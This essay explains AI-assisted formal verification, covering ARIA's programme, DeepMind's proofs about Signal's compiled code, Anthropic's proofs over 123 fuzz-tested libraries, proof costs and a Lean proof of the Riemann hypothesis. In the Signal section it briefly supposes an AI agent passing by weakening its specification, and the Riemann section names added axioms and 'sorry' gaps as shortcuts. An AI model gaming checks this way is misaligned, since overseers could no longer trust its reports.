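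Other facts suggest that this was not a simple retreat. ARIA cancelled the physical applications before the phase in which teams would have attempted proofs, so it was not reacting to failed proofs. It also says that a few of the pilots made exceptional progress and that it may extend them, which makes it less likely that the pilots discouraged it. Some of the work in the new call is also hard to specify. ARIA wants to extend proofs from programs down to the processors that run them, but the rules for how a processor behaves often exist only in prose documents hundreds of pages long, with ambiguities that come to light when two chips behave differently.

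Dalrymple's explanation, that general AI systems were acquiring the skills anyway, accounts well for the end of the machine-learning strand, but his evidence is narrower than his conclusion. ARIA illustrates this growth in skills with measurements by METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, of how long a software task they can complete. ARIA had also wanted the strand to help experts build mathematical models of complex real-world systems, and skill at software is weaker evidence of skill at such modelling.

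ARIA says it chose cybersecurity because the need is urgent. AI is making attacks cheaper now, and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Dalrymple adds that software projects show much sooner than physical ones whether an idea works. Better AI does not by itself explain the choice. If AI was learning to model physical systems, proofs about power grids should have become easier too, giving ARIA a reason to continue with them.

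Urgency is therefore a better explanation than either a retreat or better AI alone. But the effect on the dispute about recasting resembles that of a retreat, because the programme has postponed its hardest test. ARIA's applications have not yet established whether a world model of a national grid can be good enough to support a guarantee. Ammann still plans to return to energy, transport and medical devices as the tools mature, and part of the tools strand is developing languages to describe physical systems that change continuously and unpredictably. But she leaves open whether there will be another call for applications in 2027, the programme's last year.

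### Where the trust ends up

Ammann expects that as AI produces more proofs, people will mainly have to trust the specifications and the assumptions that go with them. In the grid example, nobody would need to read a million lines of AI-written proof about a neural controller, but someone would still have to decide whether 0.2 hertz is a realistic limit on unexpected events. In *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*, a 2026 letter inviting applications, Ammann says getting specifications and assumptions right for real systems "remains genuinely hard".

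ARIA is funding software that would help people write a specification by looking for unusual cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions, then compare the model with events once the system is running. In the grid example, a jump of 0.3 hertz in one second should set off an alarm. The cybersecurity projects also use human attackers, in eight-week rounds. A team spends six weeks building and proving its software, an independent "red team" attacks it for a week, and the last week goes to reviewing the results and choosing the next target. ARIA wants these attacks because a specification may be incomplete or ignore a route that real attackers use.

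AI would also help write the specifications, so people would again need to trust it to some extent, because no kernel can detect a requirement missing from the specification. Ammann accepts that how much AI can help still depends on how aligned and reliable it is.

### Deciding how much risk is acceptable

The limit on unexpected events is a factual claim that engineers can test against records. How often a grid may black out is a choice, because greater reliability usually costs more. A patient who relies on a ventilator at home may choose differently from someone struggling to pay the electricity bill. Ammann asks how to make such choices well informed and legitimate to the people they affect. Part of the programme studies how different groups can deliberate about acceptable risk, and how mathematical bargaining methods can combine their preferences even when those preferences are only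 partly known.

The best-known bargaining method comes from the mathematician John Nash. It measures how much each side gains compared with having no agreement, multiplies the gains and picks the option with the highest product. The table shows this calculation for three possible limits on blackouts, using invented numbers.

| Limit on blackouts | Patients' gain | Bill payers' gain | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
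| Strict | 8 | 2 | 16 |
| Moderate | 6 | 4 | 24 |
| Loose | 1 | 9 | 9 |

The method picks the moderate limit, which can go into the specification as an exact number. But people must first decide which groups take part in the negotiation and what happens if the groups fail to agree. Either decision can change the number, and a group that is left out has no effect on it.

Ammann lists these questions among the programme's open challenges. For her, a specification succeeds if it is close to what the affected public would endorse after reflection. This standard may be easier to meet in cybersecurity than for a power grid, because the owner of a private network can usually decide who may connect to it, while millions of people with different needs share the same electricity supply.

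## Proving the encryption code in Signal

Signal is a messaging app that uses encryption so that only the people in a conversation can read it. WhatsApp and Google Messages use the same protocol, the set of rules two phones follow to agree on secret keys and exchange messages. In November 2026, Google DeepMind released machine-checked proofs about the code that carries out this protocol. Proving encryption code is close to the best case for recasting a task into a formally checkable form, because encryption already has a mathematical purpose.

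*AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) describes these as the first proofs to connect a protocol's security guarantees to the unmodified code of a widely used implementation. Cryptographers had already proved properties of Signal's design. For example, Cryspen's *An Analysis of Signal's PQXDH* describes a machine-checked proof about the step in which two phones agree on their first shared secret. But programmers can make mistakes when they implement a sound design, and the compiler, which turns source code into processor instructions, can introduce further errors. DeepMind therefore worked with the compiled instructions.

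### What the encryption should achieve

Two phones first agree on a shared secret through a handshake called PQXDH. The recipient can be offline because each phone leaves some public keys on Signal's server in advance. "PQ" stands for post-quantum, meaning the handshake should keep messages secret even from someone with a future quantum computer.

After the handshake, the phones keep changing their keys through a mechanism called the Triple Ratchet. In a much simpler ratchet, each phone holds one secret number. For every message, it puts the number through a function that is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. This produces a key for that message and a new secret number, and the phone deletes the old one. A thief who copies Wednesday's number can't work back to Monday's keys. With this ratchet alone, the thief could still compute every later key, so Signal's phones also keep mixing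 in fresh random secrets.

DeepMind's proofs cover four properties:

- **Handshake secrecy:** An attacker cannot learn the secret that the phones agree on.
- **Authentication:** Each phone is really communicating with the holder of the key it expects.
- **Forward secrecy:** Stealing today's keys does not unlock earlier messages.
- **Post-compromise security:** Once a thief loses access to a phone, its later messages become secret again.

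### From processor instructions to a theorem

The team compiled libsignal, Signal's own implementation of the protocol, for Linux on AArch64, the 64-bit instruction set of Arm processors. A proof about the compiled code needs a world model that covers only a computer. The model, written in Lean, defines what each instruction does to memory and to the processor's registers, the small stores that hold the numbers the processor is working on. It also defines how Linux runs a program and handles its requests.

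The model has to capture the differences between similar processor instructions. Suppose a program must reject messages longer than 1,000 bytes. It compares the length with 1,000 and jumps to its rejection code if the length is larger. Arm processors have two versions of this jump. One treats the 64-bit length as a positive number, and the other treats it as negative if the first bit is 1. If an attacker sends a length in which all 64 bits are ones, the first version treats it as about 18 billion billion and rejects the message, but the second treats it as −1 and lets the message through.

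Tests at lengths of 10, 500 and 2,000 would show no difference between the correct and faulty versions. The faulty version can't be proved correct, because a proof has to cover every possible length. But if the model described the two jumps the wrong way round, Lean would accept a proof that the faulty version was correct.

Chaudhuri and colleagues use two standard kinds of proof to show that the protocol is secure. A symbolic proof assumes that encryption is perfect, so the attacker can read, block or replace anything on the network but can decrypt a message only with its key. A computational proof treats messages as strings of bits and lets the attacker run any program that finishes in a reasonable time. It shows that anyone who could break the protocol could also break one of its building blocks, such as an encryption method that cryptographers have long tried and failed to break.

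The main result is roughly that the compiled program has the four properties against every attacker the model allows, if the model is accurate and the building blocks are as strong as the proofs assume.

Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol* reports just over 1.2 million lines of Lean for the reasoning about the protocol and 5.3 million for the proof that the compiled instructions match it. These add up to the total of about 6.5 million that Chaudhuri and colleagues report. The short description attached to DeepMind's announcement, Kohli and Chaudhuri's *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini* (2026), gives only "over three million". But Schneier's *Formal Verification of the Signal Protocol Using AI* (2026) quotes the announcement itself as giving over six million, so the smaller number is probably out of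 date or a partial count.

Lean's kernel checks every step of the proof, so nobody has to read it all. Clive Robinson, a reader of Schneier's blog, asked who would ever read six million lines. By his measure of about 10,000 lines to a paperback, the proof would fill 650 paperbacks. But the proof rests on about 26,000 lines, or two and a half paperbacks, that contain the specifications and the model of the processor. People need to read these lines because the kernel cannot check that these are right, and one wrong definition could undermine the result.

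### What people did and what agents did

The work went through five stages:

1. People chose the scope and wrote instructions for the AI agents, which ran on Google's Gemini models.
2. Agents wrote the first Lean definitions of the processor and of Linux.
3. People and several AI models turned Signal's security goals into formal specifications, and human experts reviewed every one.
4. Agents searched for proofs on their own. The system accepted a proof only if Lean's kernel checked it against the approved specification, so an agent could not succeed by weakening the specification.
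5. Agents audited the result and flagged one percent of the codebase for people to examine.

If "codebase" means all of the Lean code, one percent is about 65,000 lines. The flags saved a lot of reading, but the reviewers relied on agents to notice what needed a second look. If the agents missed a problem in a proof, it would do little harm because Lean's kernel checks proofs anyway, but a problem missed in the model of the processor, which agents helped write, could do more.

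Most of the team's effort went into specifications. Chaudhuri and colleagues conclude that "once proofs become cheap, the hard question is what to prove". Chaudhuri told Wired that the team does not want AI to generate both the goals and the proofs unchecked, according to Infobae's *Google DeepMind usó IA para verificar matemáticamente la seguridad del cifrado* (2026).

The work took four weeks, whereas comparable proofs, such as the one for the seL4 operating-system kernel, took experts years. As recently as June, a talk from Lean (2026) had reported that a standard way of proving programs correct inside proof assistants, which turns the code and its specification into a list of statements to prove, had not yet scaled. But DeepMind had a head start because the Signal Foundation had already verified smaller parts of the code, so four weeks is a poor guide to how long it would take to verify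 a program that nobody has studied before. Google has not disclosed what the project cost.

The proofs found no new vulnerabilities. To check that the method could find real ones, the researchers put two previously fixed bugs back into a separate copy of the code. In both cases, according to ETV Bharat's *AlphaProof Code* (2026), the system produced a machine-checked proof that the altered version was insecure. Such a proof is stronger evidence of insecurity than a failed search for a security proof. The results also show that the specifications are strong enough to rule out those two bugs, though the researchers knew about both in advance.

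### What the proof leaves out

The team verified a harness, a small program built around libsignal. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) notes that it covers one-to-one sessions and messages but not the whole library. An iPhone runs a different compiled program, to which the theorem does not automatically apply. ETV Bharat's description of the proof as reaching "down to the exact code running on devices" is therefore too broad.

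The proof does not cover the lowest-level cryptography. Libnanews' *Signal* explains that the harness uses contracts and assumptions in its place. A contract describes what a component must do, for example that decrypting a message with the right key returns the original. Someone still has to prove that the component meets its contract. CryptoProver, an AI system from *An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries* (2026), has produced such a proof for curve25519-dalek, a library that Signal uses. But that proof covers only the source code of a portable version, not the faster versions that use processors' parallel instructions. Connecting it to DeepMind's proof about machine code would take more work.

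Other assumptions are harder to remove. Cryspen's proof treats a hash function, which scrambles data into a short code, as if it gave a truly random output for every new input, though no real function does. According to Libnanews, authentication in PQXDH still depends on older cryptography, so someone with a powerful quantum computer might be able to impersonate a user even though recorded messages would stay secret.

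Keys also have to be unpredictable. The CryptoProver paper cites a faulty change to the Debian operating system's version of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, that made its keys guessable. A program can follow a protocol perfectly and still give no protection if its random numbers are predictable.

Attackers can learn secrets from how long a program takes to run. Suppose a program checks a secret 16-byte code from left to right and stops at the first wrong byte. A guess with more correct bytes at the start takes slightly longer to fail, so an attacker can find the code one byte at a time in at most 4,096 guesses. Without timing information, the attacker might have to try all of the roughly 3.4 × 10^38 possible codes. *Relational Hoare Logic for Realistically Modelled Machine Code* (Mazzucato, Mohamed and colleagues) treats resistance to such attacks as a separate property of machine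 code. Proving it means comparing two runs with different secrets and showing that an observer could not tell them apart by timing. None of DeepMind's four properties covers timing attacks.

The rest of the app creates further risks. Tom's Hardware points out that the proof would probably not catch malicious code added to the app to copy messages. Following reports of attacks, SandboxAQ's *Protecting Signal Keys on Desktop* examines how Signal's desktop app stores its keys and shows how security hardware could protect them better. Forward secrecy doesn't stop a thief who opens the phone from reading the chat history on the screen. In April 2026, Signal and two partner organisations launched Signal Shot, a public project to verify the complete app as well as the protocol.

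Encryption stops internet providers and anyone else on the network from reading messages, even if the devices themselves are insecure. A reader of Schneier's blog therefore went too far in arguing that encryption without device security is "worse than nothing". Schneier himself said the project "seems like a good thing". Readers of his blog objected to the proof's scope and length, but none identified a false theorem.

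### Knowing whose key it is

The theorem's authentication guarantee applies to keys, but users want to know which person they are talking to. Alice's phone gets Bob's key from Signal's server. If a dishonest server sends an attacker's key instead, her phone will correctly encrypt her messages for the attacker, who can read them and pass them on to Bob.

Alice and Bob can detect the swap by comparing "safety numbers", which Signal calculates from their keys. Signal now also offers an automatic check against a public log of keys that three auditors must sign. According to The Next Web's *Cloudflare and Trail of Bits now audit who Signal says you are*, users still have to tap on the safety number screen to check a contact this way. Trail of Bits (2026), one of the auditors, says a fully malicious server could show different users different versions of the log for up to a week before their apps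 warned them.

Even when every key is right, privacy depends on what people do with the messages. Bob can forward a secret to a journalist, or Alice can send it to the wrong person. The four properties also don't include hiding that Alice and Bob are talking, or when, which may matter most to someone contacting a lawyer or a clinic.

### Why this task could be recast

The team could start from Signal's detailed published documents on how its protocol works, rather than from users' vague wishes for privacy. Similar documents exist for much other cryptographic code. Microsoft's *Verifying Rust cryptography in SymCrypt, from standards to code* describes turning a published standard into a formal specification, turning the code into a mathematical model, and proving that the two match. Cryptographers have also spent decades settling what terms such as forward secrecy mean.

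The program also has a closed interface. It takes in bytes and sends out bytes, so the specification does not need to describe what a message means or why someone sent it. The proof can assume that the attacker can do almost anything on the network, so no one has to predict human behaviour. The same caution could keep a self-driving car from ever moving, but Signal can send messages safely over a network that an attacker controls. The attacker can still block messages, so proving secrecy does not guarantee delivery.

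Secrecy alone has the same weakness as the rule that a sorted list must be in order, because a useless program can satisfy it. A program that never sends anything reveals nothing. This hardly matters for libsignal, because millions of people already use it to exchange messages, but it would matter if an AI system wrote a new messaging program to satisfy a specification that mentioned only secrecy.

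Cryptographic code is also unusually easy to check without proofs. Standards often include sample inputs with their correct outputs, and independently written programs can be tested against each other because they must work together. Philipp (2026), in *The Prover Is the Judge*, used both checks on security software that AI agents had written and verified. The sample values, the trials with other programs and human reviewers caught defects that the proof tool could not detect, even though it had confirmed 49,280 separate statements about the code. CyberScoop reports that Apple likewise combined proofs with ordinary tests for its new encryption code because it could not verify every aspect formally.

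Experts who agree on the goals can still make mistakes in their documents. Chaudhuri and colleagues found that writing specifications against real code was "a stress test for the literature". Cryptographers had earlier discovered that the written specification of Signal's ratchet allowed an attack on forward secrecy, so a program that followed the document exactly would have had the same flaw. Signal's developers fixed it once they knew. They could recognise it as an error because they already agreed on what forward secrecy required, and they did not have to negotiate an acceptable level of forward secrecy with the public, as a grid operator might for blackouts.

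## Proofs for 123 open-source libraries, and what proofs now cost

DeepMind could base its specifications on Signal's detailed documents, but most software lacks such documents. Many widely used programs do have automated tests, and in October 2026 Anthropic and Theorem, a software verification company, turned such tests into specifications. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that its AI model Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. A library is code that other programs reuse, for example to open images, so one flaw can affect thousands of programs.

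### From random tests to theorems

A fuzz test feeds a program random or deliberately mangled inputs and checks whether it crashes. Google's OSS-Fuzz project runs such tests continuously on open-source software. Each test has an entry point, a short function that takes a string of bytes and passes it to the library being tested, much as a phone passes a downloaded picture to its image decoder.

A fuzz test contains most of a specification, because it defines the inputs and what counts as a failure. But it can try only a tiny share of the possible inputs. An input of just 8 bytes has about 18 billion billion possible values, so a fuzzer that tried a million a second would need more than 580,000 years to try them all. Claude turned the tests into formal statements about every input up to a certain size, then searched for proofs.

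EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports proofs that, for 239 entry points and every input under 64 MB, the compiled program exits normally, without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed assertion. A memory-safety error is the use of memory that the program should not touch, such as the space just past the end of a list. An assertion is a condition written into the code that stops the program if it is false.

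The value of such a proof depends largely on the test's assertions. If a test only decompresses a file, a library that ignored the file and returned nothing would pass, like the sorting program that returns an empty list. If the test compresses a file, decompresses it and asserts that the result equals the original, the same kind of proof also shows that no data is lost.

### How an attempted proof exposes a bug

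In one of the bugs RBC-Ukraine lists, a counter could fall below zero during decompression and make the program write outside its memory. A simplified version shows how attempting a proof can reveal such a bug.

Suppose a decompressor has 10 bytes of space and a counter of free bytes. It writes the file in pieces and subtracts the length of each piece from the counter. After a 7-byte piece, the counter is at 3. A 5-byte piece should then take it to −2, but a 32-bit counter that cannot hold negative numbers wraps around to 4,294,967,294. The program then behaves as if it had four billion free bytes and overwrites whatever comes next in memory.

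Proving that this never happens requires an invariant, a statement that is true at the start and stays true after every piece. A suitable invariant is that the bytes written and the bytes free add up to 10. It stays true only if every piece fits into the free space. If the program doesn't check this, the proof fails at that step, which shows what kind of input would break the program. Once a programmer adds the check, the step is easy to prove, and the proof covers files with any number of pieces.

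Another bug, in an image decoder, appeared only with about 64 MB of input and more than 2 GB of memory. Fuzzers mostly try much smaller inputs, so they would be unlikely to find it. Claude also found a flaw in libexpat, a popular library for reading XML files, and a logic error that let someone bypass a restriction on loading files. Such a logic error may not cause a crash, so a no-crash proof would not necessarily rule it out.

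RBC-Ukraine reports a total of hundreds of hidden bugs. Claude also repaired bugs and wrote new proofs for the repaired programs, but those proofs do not protect anyone still running the old version.

### What the proofs cover

The proof assistant Rocq checked the proofs. Smith (2026), in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, reports 180 million lines of proof, or about 750,000 per entry point. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, reports a billion lines for the same project, so the two may be counting different things. Neither number measures how much Claude proved, because the same theorem can have a short proof or a very long one.

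The proofs rely on models of Linux and RISC-V, a processor instruction set. Most phones use Arm processors and most desktop computers use x86, so they run differently compiled versions of these libraries. The proofs also apply only to programs that carry out one sequence of instructions at a time. Two sequences running at once could both check that there was room for one more piece of a file, then write into the same space.

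Even within the model, the proofs establish far less than full correctness. An image decoder that turned every photo upside down could satisfy the no-crash property. According to RBC-Ukraine, Anthropic stresses that formally verified software can still have bugs. Keles is optimistic about verification in general but complains that people mean many different things by "formally verified".

Starting from fuzz tests does prevent one common gap. A programmer writing as kirancodes fuzzed lean-zip, a verified library for ZIP files, and crashed it with a 156-byte file. The file was labeled as containing several exabytes (billions of gigabytes) of data, and the library tried to allocate enough memory to hold it. The proofs covered compression and decompression, but nobody had verified the code that reads the archive's headers. Anthropic's proofs follow outside data from where it enters the program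 to where it leaves, so they cannot skip a stage in between. But a library may have other entry points that no fuzz test uses.

### What proofs cost before AI

The usual baseline is seL4, a small operating-system kernel (the core that controls everything else running on a computer). *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025) reports that verifying seL4's 8,700 lines of C code took 200,000 lines of proof and 20 person-years. Tom's Hardware reports that the proof took twenty years, which looks like a misreading of the same figure, since ten people could do 20 person-years of work in two years.

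That comes to about 435 lines of verified code per person-year. If we assume, for illustration, that a specialist costs $200,000 a year, each line cost about $460 to verify.

CompCert, a verified compiler for C, needed less proof for its size than seL4. Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025) says CompCert's proofs have eight times as many lines as the compiler, compared with 23 times for seL4. Tom's Hardware reports that CompCert took six years, which may also mean person-years.

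Both projects proved much more than the absence of crashes. The seL4 proof shows that the kernel does what its specification describes, and the CompCert proof shows that the compiler preserves the meaning of the programs it translates. Counting lines of proof therefore overstates how much of an advance the 123 libraries are over seL4.

### How far AI proof writing has come

The vericoding benchmark by Bursuc and colleagues contains 12,504 specifications, for which an AI system has to write a program and a proof. In 2025 the success rate was 44 percent in Verus, a tool for verifying Rust programs, compared with 82 percent in Dafny and 27 percent in Lean. Part of the difference comes from how the tools handle proofs. Dafny gives most of the proof to an automatic solver, and the programmer adds hints such as invariants when the solver can't complete it. Lean usually needs more of the argument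 spelled out.

On the narrower task of completing proofs in Dafny, the best score rose from 68 to 96 percent in about a year. Progress on the Lean tasks is less clear. When newer models from US companies tried some of them without extended reasoning, they did about as well as their predecessors. The large projects of 2026 probably owe more to agents that can work for days and retry after each failure.

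Kleppmann (2025) points out in *Prediction* that proof writing suits such agents because the checker rejects invalid proofs and they must try again. By the time of the Signal proofs, agents no longer needed the guidance that a specialist at Galois had given Claude Code in 2025.

According to Anthropic, the agents that wrote its proof of Fermat's Last Theorem produced about six billion output tokens, which is roughly 460 for each of the 13 million lines of code. At an illustrative price of $25 per million tokens, the output would cost $150,000, or a little over a cent per line. This estimate excludes the text the model had to read and the salaries of the people who built the system.

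At a cent or so per line of proof, and seL4's ratio of 23 lines of proof to one line of code, verification would cost about 27 cents per line of code. Even if AI needed proofs a hundred times as long, it would cost $27 per line, compared with $460 by hand. This estimate is rough because it applies a price from mathematics to software, and it covers only the cost of searching for a proof.

A start-up's figures also suggest that proofs now cost less. Inc. Russia reports that the researcher Chuyue Sun and her colleagues built an AI tool that completed a verification project on Signal's protocol in half a day for under $500. Three specialists had needed five months for a similar task, which would cost $250,000 at the salary assumed above. But Sun has since joined &Truth, a company that has raised $70 million to automate verification, so the company has an interest in the comparison. The Signal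 project was also probably much smaller than DeepMind's, which took four weeks.

### Four separate costs

A verified program has four costs, and AI is reducing them at different speeds.

Someone has to decide what the program should do and write it down as a formal specification. Metz notes in *Cyber Defence* that an AI system can start proving only once this is done, and that designers cannot foresee everything that will go wrong when people use the program. For Signal, writing the specification took up most of the team's effort. Anthropic and Theorem kept the effort low by reusing tests that others had written, but this limited them largely to properties those tests could express.

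**Finding the proof.** This used to be the main expense, and it is the cost that has fallen most.

Computers check the proofs, but very long proofs still take time. If a computer could check 1,000 lines a second, 180 million lines would take 50 hours. The work is easy to split up, because different computers can check the proofs for different entry points.

**Repairing the proof.** Even a small change to a program can break its proof, and so can an update to the proof tool. In *Developing Formally Proven Code with AI*, Ochem (2026) describes code for copying data in memory that he had verified seven years earlier. The newest version of the tool searches differently and can no longer prove the unchanged code. Ochem knew the code was correct but expected the repair to take several days, so he kept postponing it. He eventually gave the job to an AI agent and found this effective, partly because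 the code already contained its specification and much of the reasoning. Ochem works for AdaCore, which sells proof tools.

A proof about compiled code may also need repair when the compiler changes, because a new version can produce different instructions from the same source code.

Suppose verifying a program by hand costs as much as 100 weeks of a specialist's work, including four later releases that each need two weeks to revise the specification and four weeks to find new proofs. AI then makes finding proofs 100 times cheaper but leaves all other costs unchanged.

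| Cost, in weeks | By hand | AI finds the first proof | AI also finds the new proofs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing the specification | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| Finding the proof | 60 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Checking it | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Repairs for four releases | 24 | 24 | 8.2 |
| **Total** | **100** | **40.6** | **24.8** |

A hundredfold improvement in proof search only reduces the project's total work to about a quarter. Specification then makes up 93 percent of the remaining work, so eliminating the proof work entirely would save less than one more week. If AI-written proofs are much longer than human ones, checking them will also take longer than the table shows.

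AI might also reduce the cost of specifications. Newer benchmarks already test agents on writing formal specifications for ordinary Python programs. June Andronick and Gerwin Klein, who worked on the seL4 proof and now run the verification company Proofcraft, warn in Inc. Russia that AI-written specifications could give developers a false sense of security.

### When a proof is worth more than a test

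Nethermind argues in *Formal Verification and the Economics of Correctness* that a proof is worthwhile when it costs less than living with the uncertainty of not having one. It concludes that proofs are not worthwhile for most software, which goes against its own interest because it sells them.

Suppose a serious flaw in the program from the table would cost $10 million, and a specialist costs $4,000 a week. Proving the program by hand costs $400,000, so it pays if it lowers the chance of that loss by more than 4 percentage points. With AI help, the proof costs about $99,000 and pays if it lowers the chance by more than about 1 point.

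Nethermind mentions Balancer, a cryptocurrency trading system from which attackers took about $128 million. Even the proof by hand would be worth its cost if it lowered the chance of a loss that large by about a third of a percentage point. But to have prevented this loss, the proof would have had to cover the flaw the attackers used.

The usual alternative to proof is testing, which has also become cheaper. In *Finding bugs across the Python ecosystem with Claude and property-based testing*, Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues built an AI agent that works out general properties a program should have and tests them on many generated inputs. One property might be that sorting a list twice gives the same result as sorting it once. The agent found bugs in NumPy, SciPy and Pandas, among the most widely used Python packages for working with data.

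This kind of testing needs a stated property, just as a proof does, so a team that tests thoroughly has already written much of the specification. Cheap proof search therefore helps most where people already know what to test. In the example, adding a proof would take another 77 weeks by hand but only about 1.8 weeks with AI. The extra $7,000 or so would be worth spending if the proof lowered the chance of a $10 million loss by 0.07 percentage points beyond what testing had achieved.

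Bug hunting also creates work for other people. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) reports on Project Glasswing, through which Anthropic gives security researchers access to its most capable models. By early November, Anthropic's public register listed 5,276 confirmed flaws, of which 217 had public fixes. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the download tool cURL, received 45 reports, examined 34, and found that 19 of those were not vulnerabilities.

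Kleppmann would rather have AI prove its code correct than have people review it. But people would still have to review the specification. And when Claude fixes a real bug, the library's maintainers still have to decide whether to accept the change.

Testing can also catch problems that a proof misses, because it runs the actual program on a computer. Will Wilson, who runs the testing company Antithesis, told Inc. Russia that his company had spent millions of dollars on formal verification and that its own tests then found more defects in the verified code. Wilson sells testing, so he has an interest too, but the crash in lean-zip shows the same thing. A sensible buyer of important software would want both proofs and tests.

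### Is checkable AI uncompetitive?

Hatfield-Dodds, who argued that restricting AI to the role of a tool would be uncompetitive, works at Anthropic and is one of the researchers behind the Python testing agent. Anthropic's proofs weaken his objection for libraries that read files from untrusted sources and already have good tests. Claude did not have to be restricted to a simple tool, because Rocq checked the result regardless of how Claude searched for it. Requiring a proof for such libraries no longer looks commercially unworkable.

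Investment in verification is weaker evidence. Investors have put $295 million into Harmonic, whose proof-writing agent supports C programs and chip designs, and Inc. Russia reports that chip makers including Nvidia are testing the agent. The investment shows that investors expect a return, and the tests do not show that proofs save chip makers money.

Speed remains a problem even if proofs are cheap. In the example, every release still needs two weeks of specification work, so a competitor that skips proofs can release sooner. Inc. Russia reports that Apple has verified an encryption library but updates it cautiously because the audits take so long. Apple can tolerate this because encryption code changes slowly, but long audits would be much harder for a company that changes its app every day.

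Hatfield-Dodds's objection was also about far more than software libraries. A company that wants an AI system to negotiate contracts or care for patients has no fuzz test to start from, and a proof that the system never crashes would be of little use. If the company cannot write down what it wants, cheaper proofs will not help it compete.

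## Whether a specification is easier to check than the output

Once AI can write proofs with little effort, people mainly have to check the specification. This helps only if mistakes are easier to find in the specification than in the work itself. The best supporting example comes from mathematics, where experts took less than a day after a proof's release to certify it, even though no person could read it. Experiments on how people read other formal specifications are much less encouraging.

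### A one-line statement with a 17-million-line proof

The Riemann zeta function takes a complex number, which has a real part and an imaginary part, and returns another. It equals zero at every negative even number. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann conjectured that all its other zeros have a real part of exactly 1/2. This conjecture, called the Riemann hypothesis, matters because it would limit how irregularly the prime numbers can be spread out.

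On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he had proved the Riemann hypothesis with Claude. Head Topics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026) gives the proof's length as 17,374,215 lines of Lean in 175,187 files. Reading it at one line per second, without sleep, would take 201 days. Alpöge published a four-page note but no conventional paper, and according to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), he does not yet understand all the arguments.

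A set of formal problems from the American Institute of Mathematics includes the Riemann hypothesis as a one-line theorem whose entire content is the word "RiemannHypothesis".

### What people still had to inspect

Mathlib, a shared library of formal mathematics, defines `RiemannHypothesis` as roughly the statement that if the zeta function is zero at a number s, and s is neither 1 nor one of −2, −4, −6 and so on, then the real part of s is 1/2.

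Mathlib's definition of the Riemann hypothesis makes an exception for 1 that most textbooks don't include. The zeta function has no value at 1, but a function in Lean must return something for every input, so Mathlib assigns it an arbitrary value there. The definition excludes that point as a precaution. A reviewer has to know this to see that the exception is harmless.

Small slips in such a definition can have very different effects. If someone started the list of exceptions at −4 instead of −2, the hypothesis would be false, because the zero at −2 does not have a real part of 1/2. Nobody could prove it, and that failure would probably lead them to the mistake. But if a mistake in defining the zeta function left it with no zeros, the hypothesis would be easy to prove, because there would be nothing to check, and Lean would accept the proof despite the mistake.

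Reviewers therefore had to trust the definition of the zeta function too, and they had good reasons to. In *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, Loeffler and Stoll (2025) describe how they developed the theory of this function and its relatives, the Dirichlet L-functions, in Mathlib and used it to prove a classical theorem about primes. A badly wrong definition would probably have hindered this work, which they published long before anyone had a proof to defend.

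A Lean author can also declare any statement to be an axiom, including the one they want to prove, or leave a gap marked "sorry". noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* lists three problems that the kernel does not rule out: extra axioms, shortcuts such as "sorry", and formal statements that don't match the intended result. In the Lean community's *Zulip Chat Archive*, altered statements and added axioms come up as standard objections to claimed proofs.

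Lean's Comparator tool checks that a submitted proof establishes exactly the theorems a reviewer names, using only the axioms the reviewer permits. The reviewer supplies the theorem statements in a trusted file. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, used a similar comparison on Alpöge's five main theorems and, as Head Topics reports, found that they rely only on Lean's three standard axioms.

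### What the independent kernels add

On 21 November the Lean and Mathlib communities certified "both the statement and the proof", according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The organisations that develop Lean and Mathlib endorsed the certificate. Reviewers ran several proof checkers on an export of the proof that contained no executable code, because Lean source files can run programs while they compile, so a malicious file might interfere with the check.

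The checker con-leche accepted the proof in 3 minutes 15 seconds, while nanoda took 27 minutes 42 seconds. Con-leche also has a formal proof that it cannot accept an incorrect proof. These programs can have bugs, as can Lean's own kernel, but Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* notes that a bug in one version is unlikely to be in another. Lean runs an online arena where anyone can submit a kernel, because disagreements between kernels expose bugs.

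Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* concludes that the proof could be wrong only if all the checkers had unnoticed bugs at once. That is true of the steps in the proof. But all the checkers use the same definitions, so ten checkers would give no more protection than one against a mistake in the definition of the zeta function.

### Shorter proofs of the same statement

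On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic published two much shorter versions of the proof, also written by Claude. Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026) gives their lengths as about 300,000 and 76,000 lines. According to ITHome's *黎曼猜想 AI 证明代码暴砍 99.5%*, the original took 21 hours to compile on a powerful cloud machine, while an ordinary computer can compile the new version in an hour or two. Because the five theorems are the same, reviewers did not have to inspect a new statement, and they reran the comparison and the checkers.

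No mathematician had read even the compact version from beginning to end. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo has started turning the argument into ordinary mathematics, but his 265-page draft is incomplete. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a solution, has not decided whether to award the prize. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes the institute's president as saying the rules date from "a pre-AI era".

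Mathematicians are still working through a rival proof by Alessandro Maria Masullo, who wrote a 900-page draft without AI. His proof is far shorter than Alpöge's but takes longer to check because people have to follow every step.

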